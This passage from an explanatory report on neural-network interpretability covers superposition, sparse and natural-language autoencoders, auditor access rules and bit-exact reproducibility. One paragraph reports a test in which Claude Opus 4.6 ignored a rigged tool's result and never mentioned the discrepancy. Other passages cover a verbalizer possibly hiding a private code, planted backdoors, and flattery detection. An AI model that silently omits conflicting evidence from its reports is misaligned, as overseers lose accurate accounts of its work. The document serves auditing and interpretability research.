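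*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in a feature's pattern, adding the two products, and replacing a negative total with zero gives the value of that feature.

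| What the text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for city | Reading for date | Reading for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A date | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A city and a date | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and its value is the same for a date as for code. The date feature is spread over both neurons. The readings are exact when only one feature is present. They drop to half strength with two features, and to zero with all three, because the patterns cancel.

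The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Most features of text are sparse. For example, most sentences don't mention a city. Patterns can also overlap much less in a real model. Any two patterns in the example have an overlap of 0.5 in size, whereas two random patterns of 8,192 numbers typically overlap by about 0.01.

The 2022 study demonstrated superposition in very small networks, but superposition in large networks remains a hypothesis. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

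### Sparse autoencoders

If features really are directions, an automatic search might find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network. Investigators run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to turn each list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and to rebuild the original from it. A common loss is

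‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and no strength can be negative. The first part penalises a poor copy. The second charges for every feature in use, at a price λ that the investigators set, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with just a few features. Each feature comes with its own direction, like the patterns in the table above. Finally, a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature was strongest and gives it a name.

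A sparse autoencoder's copy always loses some of the activation, and a heavier penalty on using features makes the copy worse. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the list of features can also have gaps that are hard to predict. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, covers several other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. This last problem makes it harder to claim that the features are the model's own concepts. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work on a new variant in June.

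Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would identify only the features present at one layer, not how the model uses them.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic applied to its own models in 2025, show how features affect each other on a single prompt. Investigators run the model, list the features active at each layer and token, and calculate how much each one contributes to later features and the output. In the simplest version, the contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by a gradient. The investigators then drop the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram.

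The three-neuron network from earlier is small enough to work through by hand. Its output was 1. Neuron A had an activation of 1, and the output rises by 0.6 per unit of A, so A contributed 0.6. Neuron B contributed 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to study a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool for running code that was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the discrepancy. The graph contained an "ends in 91" feature that was already active while the model was reading the question. This feature contributed more to the final answer than the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. So the model apparently relied on an answer it had worked out before it saw the tool's output.

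This is a useful explanation of why the model ignored the tool, but it covers only one prompt and does not show how the model did the arithmetic. Dropping the weak links is also risky because many small contributions can add up, as Thompson found with the weakest cells in his circuit. A gradient describes only small changes, so the links are estimates until someone tests them with an intervention such as activation patching.

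### Descriptions in plain English

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and generates a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor must then reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

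Both copies first practise on summaries that another model has written, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. They then train together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces the ones from which the reconstructor makes the best copy. The measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the copy ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

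A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect copy. Scores reached 0.3 to 0.4 in the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 in full training, which still left between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Descriptions can score well on this measure without being readable or true, so the verbalizer could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The copies became only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

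The method has helped to explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and sometimes before the text contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An outsider with only the weights could have formed the same suspicion, but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

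Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. The verbalizer tends to get the theme right and the details wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

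Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased, and proposed a different training signal that curbs the increase. The two studies used different models and measures, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that long training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks after an early improvement. Arnold's rule about screening seems to apply here, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, which a description can achieve without being true.

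*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises another objection, that a description shows what an activation contains but not the algorithm the model is running. The verbalizer is also a large language model, so it is itself opaque and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Verbalizing also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript at one layer means generating five million tokens.

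### Asking a language model to read the weights

All these methods start from activations. A report by Takehi and colleagues suggests that a strong language model can sometimes work from the weights alone. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined the weights of small game-playing networks and identified the game. It could not tell from the weights which of two language models was prone to flattery, but it succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns, the activations that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

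To find out how much of this was reading and how much was recognition, Ahmed gave a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of image classifiers as plain text, without tools. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights. The model's arithmetic was good, and it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures, it identified that the last layer divided the ten outputs into two groups, which matched the vehicles and the animals.

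Then Ahmed put the outputs in a different order. The model still found the two groups, but it named the classes wrongly because it followed the usual order. It also answered "CIFAR-10" for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with 45% confidence, for a network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled. These were mostly single runs with one model and do not refute the results for GPT-6 Astra, but they show that a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding when the network was trained on a famous dataset. A 70-billion-weight model is also more than 500,000 times larger than the networks he used.

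### Is there a short description to find?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suspected that trained networks might be hard to understand because of the networks themselves, not the tools used to study them. People understand the fewer than 100 lines of code that define and train an image classifier, but the trained classifier has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description, and that a trained network may not have one.

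Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any handful leaves out many others that matter. They think object recognition is at least as hard to reduce to a few rules, because so much knowledge of the world is arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often carry them. No general principle yields these facts, so a network that knows them has to store them. Researchers had shrunk classifiers for a standard set of photographs to about 100,000 numbers, but the small versions were no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people should try to understand how networks learn.

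One reply is that temperature and pressure predict a great deal about a gas, even though nobody can follow every atom in it. Lillicrap and Kording answer that brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable, though they accept that a simplified description could be useful for some purposes. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) makes a more hopeful argument that, because only certain sets of weights make a network perform well, there may be a shorter account of what those sets have in common.

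Some evidence for this comes from networks that first memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the networks' internals typically become simpler when this happens. Simon and colleagues add that a good theory should leave things out, since a map as large as the world would be of little use.

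How complete a description must be depends on its purpose. Lillicrap and Kording argue convincingly that no short description could perform the network's task. But explaining why Opus 4.6 ignored a tool doesn't require knowing what it has learned about balloons, and the chemists who built HG4 needed only a partial explanation of HG3.17. A partial description is much less useful for showing that a model will never do something, because the exception may be in the part that the description leaves out.

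Lillicrap and Kording also said that writing a Go network directly, without training it, would count against their pessimism. According to Ahmed's summary, GPT-6 Astra has now written a Go-playing network of about 1.5 million weights without gradient descent. That network is small, and no person wrote it. The 2019 paper had already suggested that a superhuman AI might one day understand networks that people never will.

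### Who can look inside

Developers have full access to their own models. People who download an open-weight model get the weights and can compute activations and gradients from them, but they usually don't get the training data. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an exception, a Swiss project that released a 70-billion-weight model along with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. They acknowledge that fully open models are increasingly rare and less capable than the best open-weight ones.

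Outside evaluators of closed models get much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Their access can also be brief; Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024. Black-box tests can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can show that a model has none. They also provide little evidence about the cause of a failure, so a developer may train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying problem. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training only suppressed. However, cryptographic theory shows that even someone with all the weights may be unable to find every behaviour that another person has planted.

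Developers worry that white-box audits could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors do. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors should have. It points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and measure the system's actual behavior. These are good reasons to run such tests, but they don't justify denying auditors further access.

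European law now lets the European Commission, as regulator, evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and demand access, with fines for companies that refuse, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. Detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, list model weights and source code among the things the Commission may request.

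The EU's code of practice calls for the companies that sign it to give adequate access to the outside evaluators they bring in. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives activations and gradients as examples of such access. The code's wording is loose, and Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access with minimal information would already match what it calls "best practice".

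California lets companies design and disclose their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill lacks this requirement, and that the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

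## Exact reproducibility: what repeats and what does not

Neither Thompson nor the enzyme chemists could repeat a test exactly. A trained network is a list of numbers with fixed rules for using them, so it ought to give the same result every time. In practice, whether it does depends on what someone is trying to repeat.

| What someone repeats | Do the results match bit for bit? |
|---|---|
| A forward pass on the same type of chip, with the same software and batch size | Almost always |
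| A request to a busy server | Often not, unless the server runs special software |
| A forward pass on a different type of chip | Usually not, though slower software can achieve it |
| A training run | Only if the developer has prepared for it |
| An agent's episode in a live environment | No, because the environment changes |

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits. Every addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. Take 0.1 and 1e20, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the usual 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 digits:

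(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the huge number, so it is lost. In the second, the huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. Horace He gives this example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), along with a list of eight numbers that gave 102 different totals when added in different orders.

A forward pass consists largely of long sums, usually computed on graphics chips (GPUs), which have many cores that work at the same time. A small program called a kernel splits each sum among the cores. Servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and the best way to split the work depends on how many requests are in the batch.

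Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers on two cores. With only one request, the kernel gives each core half of the sum so that neither is idle. With four requests, each core has enough to do already, so the kernel lets one core add up all four numbers in turn. Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps only three digits:

- One request: (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4) becomes 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.
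- Four requests: ((1,000 + 4) + 4) + 4 stays at 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 as it arrives.

Kernels usually keep about seven digits while adding, so the real differences are much smaller. Most have no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text.

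In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with other traffic. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but they diverged quickly after the first mismatch.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether greedy decoding (temperature zero) gives the same text every time by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

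All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The remaining differences arose at later tokens.

The answers varied because the batch size depended on how busy the server was. A popular explanation had been that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. But the kernels in a typical forward pass use a fixed order for any given batch size, and when He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a single user can't control what other people send.

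The remedy is batch invariance, which means a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. He wrote kernels that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

The batch-invariant kernels were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds.

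### The same bits on another card

An investigator who controls the whole computer can instead keep the batch size fixed and use standard kernels. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found in tests that repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and way of dividing the model among GPUs stayed the same. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

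Results also matched between two separate A100 cards, which Cankaya rented from different cloud companies. GPUs vary physically, and manufacturers switch off defective cores. An H100 chip has room for 144 cores but ships with 132 active. These variations don't affect the results because digital circuits treat every voltage as 0 or 1, which removes small physical differences at each step. Thompson's circuit, which evolved without that convention, did worse when moved to another region of the same chip.

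The only truly random results in Cankaya's tests came from atomic additions, in which several cores add to one running total in whatever order they finish. A few kernels for models with compressed weights use them. The results of one model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated exactly with one such kernel but not with another.

*LLM-42* and He's article state that forward passes avoid atomic additions, which is usually true. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an exception on Nvidia's GH200 chip, where a rerun matched the first run at only 30% of positions. One library's attention kernel caused the mismatch, and PyTorch's deterministic setting did not fix it. Disabling that kernel made every position match and did not slow the model. An investigator should check that a setup gives the same results when rerun before relying on it.

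Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU. This required copying how each chip adds and its approximations of functions such as exponentials, which Cankaya recorded for every possible 32-bit input. In one test on the attention part of a small language model, the program matched the GPU on all 71 million intermediate numbers. By contrast, Thompson and Layzell's simulation of the evolved circuit never distinguished the two tones.

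Cankaya's aim is to let rival countries check each other's claims about what their AI computers are doing. An inspector could recompute a random sample of the recorded work and look for mismatches. If 0.1% of the records were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of containing at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

For this to work, the operator has to record the GPU type, the exact weights, how work was divided among the GPUs, the software versions and the batch size of every forward pass. Upgrading Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's activations by 1 to 5%, although a later upgrade from 12.8 to 12.9 had no effect.

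### Making repeatable answers cheaper

Batch-invariant kernels are slow because they have to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Gond and colleagues measured the slowdown in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers. Its deterministic mode reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 24 to 36%. The mode also applied to the whole batch, so when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, their combined speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

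Their alternative generates tokens with the fast kernels and then checks them in fixed-size groups. If a token does not match, the software discards it and everything after it, and continues from the checked version. Only requests that need exact repetition go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, the speed was 911 tokens per second. When every request needed checking, the software recomputed at most 11% of the tokens.

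Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant by adding dummy requests, and process each new prompt separately. Their system handled 15 to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a pair of attention kernels that divide the work differently but add in the same order. DeepSeek calls the overhead negligible.

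Large models also run on several GPUs at once. Each GPU computes part of a sum, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the additions are grouped. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran an eight-billion-weight model in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. They fixed the random numbers used for sampling. On problems from a mathematics competition, the 12 configurations gave 12 different texts. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different texts to about eight.

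To get the same text from every configuration, Zhang and colleagues made each one add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, using the same pairings regardless of the number of GPUs. Answers took 22 to 63% longer than with standard software.

### Agreement between different GPUs

A different type of GPU may use different kernels and round differently inside its circuits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of Nvidia GPU, using three small models and four sets of mathematics and science problems. With standard software and greedy decoding, at least two of the GPUs produced different texts for 31 to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and problem set.

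Near-ties between the two most probable tokens are common enough that switching GPUs can change a long answer. At about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. Switching to another GPU typically changed the ratio of their probabilities by about 6%. If the switch changed one token in 500 on average, a 500-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change.

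Computing with more digits makes such changes rarer but does not eliminate them. With 32-bit arithmetic, answers to at most 0.51% of problems still differed between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic and avoiding the GPUs' fastest multiplication units, whose rounding varies between generations. All the answers then matched in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, one answer differed because of an attention kernel they had not replaced.

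### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat because each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a rounding difference carries forward. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs that differ only in such tiny effects can end with meaningfully different models. It adds that PyTorch's deterministic mode covers only runs that use the same release on the same platform.

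Calculating gradients also uses atomic additions more often than the forward pass does. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to avoid them in attention, in which each core keeps its own total and the software adds the totals in a fixed order. DeepSeek wanted repeatable training partly to investigate loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error. If a spike recurs whenever the training is rerun, researchers can return to just before it and look for the numerical cause.

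Repeatable training is increasingly standard in industry, according to *DASH* (2026), which presents a schedule that makes one of its slowest steps up to 1.28 times faster. Even when a developer can repeat its own run, outsiders would need the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software and the hardware to do the same, according to Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Publishing all of this would still not guarantee the same weights, though Hatta cites an earlier system that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying their sources of randomness.

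In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) made training match on chips from different manufacturers by making the sums exact. The order of additions does not matter if none of them needs rounding. They trained a model with four-bit numbers, which are so coarse that a GPU's normal 24 bits of precision were enough to add up their products exactly for 99.2% of the results. Their software checks whether a fast result is certain to be exact, and computes an exact one if it is not.

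An eight-billion-weight model trained for 200 steps had bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs throughout. Full training of a large model takes far more steps. At the larger input sizes tested, exact reproducibility made each step 12 to 61% slower. An earlier system for repeating training on different hardware took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

Rounding differences can also ruin a training run. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program and calculate the gradients with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so they get slightly different probabilities for the same tokens.

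*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tracked this problem over 300 steps of training a 30-billion-weight model. With standard programs, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. The score kept improving when the researchers made the two programs agree exactly, partly by combining results as whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Each step then took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with the standard programs.

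Exact agreement may not always be necessary. A standard statistical correction prevented a collapse in an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, though a similar correction failed to prevent one in Zhu and colleagues' run.

### What an investigator gains

When a network's runs repeat exactly, an investigator can establish a neuron's effect on the output for a given input by running the network once as it is and once with the neuron disabled, without the long observation that Thompson needed after clamping a cell.

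The comparison is less clean if the change also affects the size of the computation. Adding a word to a prompt makes it longer, so the kernels may divide their sums differently, which can change the rounding. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* reports that running the same model with and without batching gave the same text in only 20 of 32 cases, although the two methods would be equivalent without rounding. Investigators comparing two prompts should keep them the same length in tokens or check that the effect is larger than rounding could produce.

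Exact repetition also lets investigators branch a run from a saved state. They save the text so far, the activations the model will reuse and the state of the random number generator, then continue from that point as often as they like, with a different change each time. For example, they could stop the Feynman answer after token 102, force the model to write "New York City", and see what else changes. Developers can branch training runs the same way if they save the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data.

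Rhyner and colleagues point out that if a published training run is exactly reproducible, outside auditors could rerun it to verify that the released weights came from the stated data and code. Without this check, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model) might go unnoticed.

But reproducing an output does not explain it. A batch-invariant server writes the same sentence about Feynman's birthplace every time, so repeating the run adds no information. The repeated sentence doesn't show why the model produced those words, or that another wording was nearly as probable, which the variation between runs on the ordinary server happened to reveal.

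Repeating a run does not show what the model will do with other inputs either. A prompt with one word changed is a new computation, and the only sure way to find out the result is to run it. Repeating a test on one setup can also hide the fact that an equally valid setup gives a different score. Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the number of GPUs shifted a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition by more than 4%. Deliberately varying the conditions gives a better estimate of how well a model performs in general.

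### Agents and models that keep learning

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Even if its arithmetic repeats exactly, a second run may differ from the first because the websites it visits have changed.

Cooper and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem because the standard template for one of their models inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs for this reason alone. The differences looked like a hardware fault until they traced them to the date. An agent reads much more from its surroundings than a date, and when several agents work together, a change in one can spread to the others.

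One solution is to record every response the agent receives and replay it later. This can reproduce an episode exactly, which is useful for finding out what went wrong. It works less well for branching, because if investigators change something and the agent visits a different page, the recording contains no response for that page.

Investigators can solve this by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that they can save and restore along with the model. However, the agent may behave differently there than it would with real websites and people. In a live environment, some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

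DeepSeek names online learning, in which a model goes on learning while people use it, as a direction for future research. To repeat an answer such a model gave last Tuesday, an investigator would need the weights as they were at that moment. Saving a full copy of a large model after every update would take a lot of storage. If the training is exactly repeatable, it would be enough to save the starting weights and a complete record of what the model learned from, and then recompute the later weights.

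### Networks on analogue chips

Some researchers want to give up exact repetition to save energy. In an analogue chip, a weight can be a physical quantity, such as how easily current flows through a component. The currents from many components add up in a wire without digital arithmetic. But no two components are exactly alike, so the same weights produce different results on different chips.

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for networks whose weights are useful only on one particular piece of hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware". He thinks the loss may be worth it, and *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) quotes a passage in which he suggests that mortal computation may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts.

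A network can learn to work around the flaws of its own chip, as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, but it then depends on that chip. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design for such a chip, treats this dependence as an advantage, because training on the real chip lets the weights compensate for its fixed flaws.

Even a complete specification would then leave out part of what made the network work, as with Thompson's circuit. An investigator would lose some white-box access as well as exact reproducibility. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) adds that backpropagation is poorly suited to analogue hardware, where mismatched components cause errors in the gradients.

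On real chips, the variation can be modest. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports tests of five copies of a chip that sorts inputs into classes, with ten repeats on each. The network first existed as software, so the researchers could compare the chips with the original. Repeated tests on the same chip varied by less than 0.14% (one standard deviation). The average difference from the software ranged from 0.84% on the best chip to 2.18% on the worst.

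For 90.3% of the test samples, every chip gave the same class as the software in every test. The network had learned its weights in software, so it had not adapted to any one chip. A network trained on a single analogue chip could depend much more on that chip, and *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* concludes that each system needs its own training or at least some fine-tuning.

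## Cheap intervention: ablation, patching, steering and editing

When a computation repeats exactly, the effect of a change is a simple subtraction:

effect = output with the change − output without it

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the difficulties of studying neural networks are almost the reverse of those in most causal research. Investigators can see everything and make long series of changes quickly, but the parts they change have no obvious meaning.

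The four common kinds of intervention all work on the three-neuron network from earlier. With its original weights and inputs of 1 and 2, neuron A's activation was 1, neuron B's was 0.5, and the output was 1.

| Intervention | Formula | Example | New output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | a becomes 0, or another uninformative value | B goes from 0.5 to 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Activation patching | a(x) becomes a(x′) | B goes from 0.5 to 1.75, its value for inputs of 2 and 1 | 2 | +1 |
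| Steering | a becomes a + αv | B goes from 0.5 to 1 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Weight editing | W becomes W + ΔW | C's weight on A goes from 0.6 to 1.6 | 2 | +1 |

In this notation, x is the input under study, x′ is another input, W is the set of weights, and a is an activation or, in a large model, usually a list of activations. The vector v is a direction in the space of those activations, such as the difference between the average activations for polite and rude text, and the number α sets how far steering moves the activations along v. Ablation, patching and steering last only as long as the software applies them, whereas an edited weight keeps its new value.

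### How GPT-2 small picks a name

One of the best-known studies of this kind used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, and the study used this difference as its measure of success.

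They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent directly to the output with what it sent on a similar sentence with three different names, which has no right answer because no name is repeated. For three heads, this greatly reduced the score difference. These heads attended mostly to Mary, and further tests showed that they copy whichever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers.

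To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, the researchers patched the connections from earlier heads into the name movers. They found four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from John. Those four depend on other heads that detect when a name appears for the second time. The model therefore seems to find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

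The researchers' final circuit, meaning the set of parts responsible for a behaviour, had 26 heads. It kept 87% of the score difference when they ablated the attention heads outside it. It also led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out repeated names, a second mention of Mary should confuse it, and adding one raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. (They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.)

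Then they ablated all three name movers together. The score difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected, because eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, made up for most of the loss.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. The 26 heads are therefore a real part of the explanation, but they don't work independently of the rest of the model.

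### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two numbers, and two parts each supply a 3:

- Both parts intact: max(3, 3) = 3
- One part ablated: max(0, 3) = 3
- Both parts ablated: max(0, 0) = 0

Ablating either part alone has no effect, but ablating both has an effect of −3. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Chemists had the same problem with the mutation M84C, which did not improve the enzyme HG3 by itself but improved it greatly in combination with K50Q.

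The real backup heads behave somewhat like this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

Conversely, a part doesn't necessarily do a job just because the job fails without it. Disabling one transistor can stop a computer game even if that transistor isn't specific to the game. Wang and colleagues also ablated GPT-2 small's layers of ordinary neurons one at a time, and only the loss of the first layer seriously harmed performance on the name task. That layer may supply something that every task needs, rather than work out who received the drink. The result also doesn't show that the later layers are irrelevant, because the model could not do the task at all when the researchers ablated all of them together.

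If removing a part breaks a behaviour, the network, in that state, needed the part with everything else in place. Investigators need more evidence to say what the part does, such as the tests showing that name movers copy names. They would also have to rule out backups before saying that a part does nothing.

### The price of testing every pair

The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, for a total of 5,120 heads. Testing each head individually takes 5,120 ablations, and testing every pair takes about 13.1 million (5,120 × 5,119 ÷ 2).

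Testing one ablation on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would cost about 3 cents, assuming a GPU rents for $3 per hour. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is 140 billion operations per token for this model. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the test would take about 35 seconds of GPU time.

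| What to ablate | Number of tests | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head | 5,120 | 50 | $150 |
| Every pair of heads | 13.1 million | 127,000 | $380,000 |
| Every set of three | 22.4 billion | 217 million | $650 million |

These rough figures leave out researchers' time, and a model that uses ten times as many weights per token would cost about ten times as much. Still, 3 cents is very little for an experiment on a system this complicated, and a student could afford $150 for a complete survey of single heads. But backups can come in groups larger than pairs. GPT-2 small had three name movers and eight backups, and nobody can search every set of 11 heads in a large model.

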